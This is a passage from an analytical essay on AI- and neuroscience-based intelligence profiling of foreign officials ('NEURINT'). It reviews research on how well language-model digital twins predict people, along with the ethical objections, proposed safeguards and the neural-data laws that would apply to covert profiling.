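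The scan used a method called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Thirty-three participants from eight countries proposed issues, which the organisers merged into a list of 62. Each participant privately scored every issue from 0 to 1,000 for combined plausibility, novelty and impact. The organisers put the scores on a common scale, shortlisted the highest-scoring issues, and assigned at least two "cynics" to research each one. Twenty participants discussed the shortlist at a workshop in Boston on 17 and 18 June 2022 and scored it again. The final list has twelve issues, and NEURINT appears under "AI-enabled neurocognitive monitoring and neuromodulation".

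The workshop's time estimates are weaker evidence against the 2026 claim than their publication date suggests, because the workshop took place several months before the release of ChatGPT. Its participants could not have taken account of the AI agents on which Giordano and Annett rely. Of the original 33 participants, 26 came from the humanities and social sciences, and Hereth and colleagues warn that the estimates may be inaccurate. Hereth and colleagues' version of NEURINT is more demanding than Giordano and Annett's because it includes stimulating analysts' brains with electric currents or magnetic fields. Giordano and Annett could bring the date forward partly because AI had improved and partly because their design no longer depends on the hardest neuroscience. Its success now depends largely on the digital twins.

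### How well digital twins predict people

Researchers have tested digital twins on ordinary volunteers by giving a language model a large amount of information about one person, asking it new questions and comparing its answers with that person's.

The best-known early results are encouraging. In 2024, Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. Because people do not always give the same answer twice, the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68%, the twin scores 0.85. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins scored 0.83 on a large American social survey, or 0.86 when the model also had survey answers. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.74, so the interviews helped. The twins scored only 0.66 on economic games,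 in which people make choices instead of reporting opinions.

A second project, Twin-2K-500, used more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) puts the twins' average accuracy at 71.7%, about 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered again. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects researchers looked for.

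Peng, Gui, Toubia and colleagues (2025) then ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 volunteers back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, registered in advance, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with the error expressed as a share of the answer scale. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' and people's answers, which shows how well the twins captured differences between people.

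| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means an error of about one and a half points. Twins built from hundreds of personal answers were statistically no more accurate than twins built from a few facts such as age, religion and party. The extra answers did improve the correlation, so the twins were somewhat better at ranking people. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

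Twins of populations did not do much better. On average, their mean answer differed from the human mean by about a third of a standard deviation, which the researchers calculated is roughly as accurate as asking ten people. Ten honest answers from a closed country could be useful, but they would be too few to base a military operation on.

Better models may improve these results, although the team gained little by switching to GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro. The highest correlation from any version was 0.232. Changing how the model uses the data may be more promising. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced each person's full survey record with a representation that picks out the answers relevant to each new question. With this change, the share of answers that GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, predicted exactly rose from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey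 and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another.

Other recent work suggests that a model can have a low average error and still reveal little about individuals. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), researchers had models answer personality questionnaires as particular people would, using texts those people had written. Many of the models gave answers close to what they would have predicted for anyone. Such models will miss unusual people, who are often the ones an intelligence service most needs to understand.

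Researchers have also begun to use twins for the work of the 2016 test bed. That year's Pentagon collection included fMRI responses to three anti-smoking advertisements. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) instead used twins to predict how 301 young adult smokers would rate messages encouraging them to quit. The results were promising, partly because the twins used each smoker's ratings of earlier messages. An influence campaign would lack such ratings, since members of a hostile group will not rate a series of draft messages. The researchers have also not yet tested whether messages chosen in this way change behaviour.

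### From volunteers to foreign leaders

The volunteers in these tests answered hundreds of questions and had little reason to lie. A foreign leader does not fill out questionnaires, reads speeches that other people wrote, and may want opponents to misjudge him. If he suspects they are modelling him, he can act with the model in mind.

Leaders do leave decades of speeches, decisions and biographies, far more than any volunteer provides, which might make a twin of a president better than a twin of a shopper. But this record also makes the twin hard to test, because a language model asked to predict a famous past decision may simply repeat it from its training data. Peng and colleagues saw signs of this when their twins showed a strong effect in a classic psychology experiment but failed to show the same kind of effect in a new one.

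The twins were also less accurate for people whose political views were not moderate, and their answers to political questions correlated less with the real ones. Their answers showed more knowledge and better reasoning than those of the people they represented, and rated other people as fairer and more trustworthy. If the same biases carry over to leaders, a twin of a suspicious, badly informed autocrat would be too reasonable. Planners who relied on it might expect him to recognise a bluff or accept a sensible compromise when he would do neither.

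An agency could find out how serious the problem is by recording its twins' forecasts of decisions that leaders have not yet made, and later comparing them with forecasts from country specialists and from the same language model told only each leader's office, age and country. The last comparison matters most for NEURINT, because in the volunteer study a few basic facts did almost as well as a detailed personal record. Any one leader rarely makes important decisions, so the agency would have to follow many leaders for years to learn whether its twins were better than a generic guess.

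## The ethical and legal dispute

Wurzman and Giordano ended their 2014 chapter by warning about the kind of work they recommended. They wrote that people tend to treat provisional findings about the brain as settled truth, and that agencies may reach harmful conclusions if they ignore unresolved questions about how brain activity relates to the mind. Their example was a contractor who was about to take over an interrogation although he had never interrogated anyone. He thought this didn't matter because he was a psychologist and "science is science." Wurzman and Giordano also accepted that neuroweapons threaten people's autonomy and free will, possibly more than psychological weapons alone could.

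Giordano raised a similar concern about public safety the same year. Terrorist attacks and mass killings had led the public and policy-makers to ask whether brain science could help identify violent people before they acted. In *Deliver us from evil?*, Giordano, Kulkarni and Farwell (2014) discussed the technical limits of the available methods and warned against overstating what they could do.

### The rules the authors proposed

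By 2017 Giordano and colleagues had set out three criteria for using neuroscience in security work. The work should emphasize preventing war. Agencies should use only the least harmful methods, and only against a realistically identified threat. Any use must be permissible under the strictest current international legal standards.

They suspected that existing rules were inadequate for dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, and suggested stricter regulation of research intended for war. The American policy they cited mainly concerns dangerous germs and toxins, so it would not apply to software that profiles a diplomat.

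For the AI version of NEURINT, Giordano and Annett offer five safeguards:

- Analysts should be open about their assumptions whenever operational security permits.
- Every computed assessment should include an estimate of its uncertainty.
- Several competing models should routinely challenge the prevailing conclusion.
- People must review consequential decisions.
- Ethical norms, legal authorities, constitutional protections and international obligations must inform all use.

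The first three would mainly make assessments more reliable, and none of the five rules out any target or technique. The last is weaker than the 2017 criterion on international law, which would have stopped an unlawful operation. A planner can let international obligations "inform" an operation and then go ahead anyway.

Giordano and Annett support their rule against full automation by citing Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so an agency that fully automated its assessments of foreign leaders would not violate it. But Giordano and Annett also appeal to the principle behind the directive, and that principle does carry over to intelligence work. They concede that having a person in the loop does not guarantee ethical use.

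### Marks and the interrogation room

The bioethicist Jonathan Marks made the most detailed case against trusting security agencies with such tools. He published it in 2010 and adapted it for the book, edited by Giordano, that contains the NEURINT chapter. Marks calls his position "neuroskepticism", meaning a healthy doubt about claims for the practical uses of neuroscience. He argues that people find neuroscience more persuasive than its evidence warrants, and that agencies have already used weak science to justify abuse.

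For the first claim, Marks relies on two experiments from 2008. Deborah Weisberg and colleagues found that people without expertise were more satisfied with explanations of psychological findings that included irrelevant neuroscience, especially when the explanations were bad. David McCabe and Alan Castel found that readers rated the reasoning in articles more highly when a brain image accompanied them. The image effect was small, and when Robert Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 with nearly 2,000 people, they found little or no effect. The effect of neuroscientific wording has proved more robust. It also matters more for NEURINT because its products would usually be written assessments.

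Marks's evidence of abuse is stronger because it comes from official records. He and a colleague used freedom of information requests to obtain documents on 768 polygraph tests that the US Air Force conducted in Iraq between 2004 and 2006. About 47% indicated no deception and 46% indicated some. The official summary concluded that detainees were as likely as not to have committed the acts in question, although only a tenth of the requests for polygraph tests gave enough detail to test a detainee about a specific event. Two polygraphers described interrogators using a failed test as a "hammer" against the detainee. Interrogators regularly did this even to detainees who had passed. One examiner who had taken part in 240 tests saw the tactic produce something of value once.

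Marks feared that brain scans would be used in the same way. He told Medical Xpress (2008) that fMRI might become "a license for further abuse of detainees", because a scan could convince interrogators that they were holding a terrorist. Judges can exclude doubtful evidence from a trial, as they did in the Semrau case, but interrogators can rely on a scan without a judge's approval.

His examples involve polygraphs and psychologists, not neuroscience, and he acknowledges that it has been difficult to corroborate a claim that interrogators had already used fMRI on terrorism suspects. But the examples expose a weakness in the safeguards. Polygraphers in Iraq complained that interrogators misused the tests despite repeated briefings, so there is little reason to expect that a caveat in a NEURINT report would restrain an interrogator who wanted a confession. NEURINT's attention to the analyst's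 bias would help only if the people who act on the report were also attentive to bias.

Marks describes a related problem at the top of government. In 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the United Nations satellite photographs of Iraqi sites and said they were hard for an ordinary person to interpret. His audience had to trust the experts' captions, and the photographs made the experts seem indispensable. Inspectors later found no active programme to build weapons of mass destruction. A president who receives a forecast from a digital twin would depend just as much on its makers. Giordano and Annett's competing models could reduce this dependence, provided the president is told when the models disagree.

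### Preparedness or abstention

Some scientists want no involvement in such work. Gina Rippon and Carl Senior replied to Marks with an article entitled "Neuroscience has no place in national security". In a blog post that the Potomac Institute summarised, Giordano argued against such avoidance and called for "some – but certainly not all" neuroscientists to join the debate as experts.

Wurzman and Giordano argued more fully in 2014 that it was foolhardy to expect ethical concerns to stop the development of neuroweapons, since hostile states or groups could pursue them secretly, beyond the reach of international rules. They therefore wanted to combine precaution with preparedness, which means knowing what is technically possible, who is working on it and why, what might result, and how to counter it. Giordano and DiEuliis (2021) wrote that rival nations and other groups were already invested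 in such methods, so it was important to define what the tools can and cannot do.

Tennison and Moreno (2012), in *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*, supported part of this argument but were more critical of the military. They thought cutting ties between public science and defence might only drive the research underground, where the public could not hold anyone accountable for it. They also saw a conflict between scientists, who want rigorous validation, and security agencies, which want the most promising solution they can deploy and may deploy it too early. Tennison and Moreno asked neuroscientists to consider the military uses of their work even when no security agency funds it, and to help write the rules. Their model was the nuclear scientists who contributed to the test-ban treaties of the 1960s. Tennison and Moreno later worked with Giordano on *Security threats versus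 aggregated truths*, a chapter about the same ethical issues.

The preparedness argument is a convincing reason to study what rivals are doing, but a much weaker reason to do the same to them. If a rival profiles American negotiators from video, the United States needs to know whether the method works and how to protect its negotiators. It may have to build an experimental version to find out. It does not have to profile the rival's ministers, and doing so would not protect its own people. The threat of retaliation can deter a nuclear attack, but having its own officials profiled is unlikely to stop a government from profiling foreigners.

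Wurzman and Giordano argue that because preparedness requires surveillance, it becomes more important to develop and use many of the neurotechnologies in their chapter. But an agency can learn about a foreign laboratory from publications, budgets and ordinary spying, without developing or using these neurotechnologies itself.

Preparing for the threat can also make it worse. In *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) warn that fear of falling behind could lead states to abandon ethical and legal limits and adopt riskier technology. Their main concern is a race to enhance soldiers, but competition could just as easily encourage agencies to use profiling methods before anyone has validated them.

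### Profiling a foreign official

Suppose an agency wants to profile a deputy foreign minister who is negotiating over a disputed border. It gathers forty hours of his speeches and interviews, plus intercepted video calls. Software measures his pauses, pitch, gaze and facial movements. An analyst concludes that he dreads public humiliation and makes rash decisions when tired.

The operation easily meets the criterion of preventing war, since the talks are meant to avoid one. But agencies can claim that most intelligence work helps prevent war, so the criterion rules out little. The criterion is also hard to reconcile with the 2017 paper's proposal to use psychological manipulation in support of force.

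The criterion of least harm is harder to meet. Profiling the minister is much less harmful than shelling the border, but the agency should also compare it with asking diplomats who know him, which is less intrusive and may be just as informative. To compare them fairly, the agency would have to know how often such profiles are wrong, because soldiers may die if the analyst wrongly concludes that the minister is bluffing.

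An agency that strictly applied the requirement of a realistic threat could also never validate the method on the people it was meant for. To measure the error rate, it would have to follow officials, most of whom would pose no threat. Volunteers would be a poor substitute.

The minister has not consented, but nobody consents to being spied on, and he knows that foreign governments study him. His wife and children also appear in the intercepted calls, and their lack of consent is a stronger objection because they hold no office.

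Mental privacy, a person's control over what others learn about their thoughts and feelings, is a separate matter. The minister made his speeches public without choosing to reveal his dread of humiliation. An accurate profile would expose this private fear. If the profile is wrong, it reveals nothing about him, but the agency may act on a fear he does not have. Better science would therefore reduce the harm from error but worsen the invasion of privacy.

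Much depends on how the agency uses the profile. Its negotiators could let the minister present a compromise as his own idea, which spares him embarrassment and leaves him free to refuse. Or they could impair his judgement by dragging the talks out until three in the morning and planting a false story that his president is about to dismiss him. Both plans use the same profile, so rules about collecting data cannot allow one and forbid the other.

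Wurzman and Giordano do not draw an ethical line between rapport and manipulation, and in 2014 they listed both among NEURINT's possible uses. The 2017 criteria might permit a plan to exhaust and deceive a target, since a defender could argue that a sleepless night and a lie are less harmful than a war. A workable rule would have to restrict manipulation directly, for instance by forbidding methods that depend on exhausting or deceiving the target. Intelligence services would resist such a rule because deception is a large part of their work.

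### What the law covers

Recent laws on neural data would hardly affect this operation. Legislators wrote them mainly to regulate companies, such as those that sell brain-sensing headsets. California amended its consumer privacy law in 2024 to protect information obtained by measuring a person's nervous system, but it excluded anything "inferred from nonneural information", which covers all of the minister's profile. The law also applies to businesses, not government agencies, so an intelligence service does not need a national-security exemption. Colorado's 2024 law also defines neural data by measurement of the nervous system.

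The MIND Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, is broader. It would have the Federal Trade Commission study neural data together with other data that can reveal mental states, such as voice, eye movements and facial expressions. The minister's profile fits that description, but the bill mainly calls for a study, and the commission regulates commerce, not espionage.

Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to require the law to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American headset company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment. If an intelligence agency profiled a Chilean minister from video, he would have a harder case because nobody would have recorded his brain activity.

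Zhukoff (2026), in *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, uses a definition of neurotechnology that covers computer models that predict mental states from behaviour, so it would include the minister's profile. Zhukoff also suggests that the amendment can serve as a state's claim to authority over its population's minds against foreign influence, although its drafters did not present it that way. This interpretation suits the minister's case, but Zhukoff warns that governments could use the same claim to justify controlling what their own citizens think. In any case, a Chilean court has little power over a foreign intelligence service.

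UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers neural data and some bodily and behavioural data that can reveal mental states, but it does not legally bind governments.

The constitutional protections that Tennison and Moreno discuss would not help the minister much either. They write that a compulsory brain scan might violate the American guarantee against self-incrimination because a scan, unlike a fingerprint, is bound up with the defendant's mind. It might also be an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. But the minister is not on trial, and the US Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a foreigner's property abroad from American searches.

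International law offers more protection, at least on paper. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy and freedom of thought. It forbids only arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, so governments can argue that security justifies spying, but it allows no such exception for freedom of thought. The United States has long maintained that the covenant does not bind it outside its territory. If "the most stringent" standards in the 2017 criteria include the covenant's application abroad, an American agency would have to follow a stricter interpretation than its own government accepts. Giordano and his co-authors do not say whether they intended this.

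A captured officer has clearer protection than the minister. The Geneva Conventions forbid any coercion of prisoners of war to extract information, so the criterion would rule out forcing one into a scanner. No comparable rule covers someone whom an agency studies from a distance, and diplomats have barely begun to discuss one. According to Mantellassi and Madziwa, most UN work on neurotechnology has taken place in the Human Rights Council and UNESCO, while disarmament and security forums have paid it little attention. Their primer covers interrogation and intelligence, but its legal discussion focuses on soldiers who use brain–computer interfaces.

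Few laws constrain covert profiling, so limits on it would depend heavily on review inside government. Giordano and Annett recommend legal review, neuroethical guidance and independent validation, but do not say who should have the power to stop a project. In the book that Giordano edited, Gary Marchant and Lyn Gaudet propose a more definite procedure, in which military and intelligence agencies would assess how a new technology could affect civilians, much as American agencies already assess environmental effects. A Pentagon office would check any finding that the effects were minor, and an outside committee with security clearances might review the full assessments. For NEURINT, such a committee could ask what would happen if police forces or employers acquired the profiling software. However, Marchant and Gaudet would not let anyone challenge an assessment in court, and the environmental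 process they use as a model requires an agency to consider less harmful alternatives but not to choose one.
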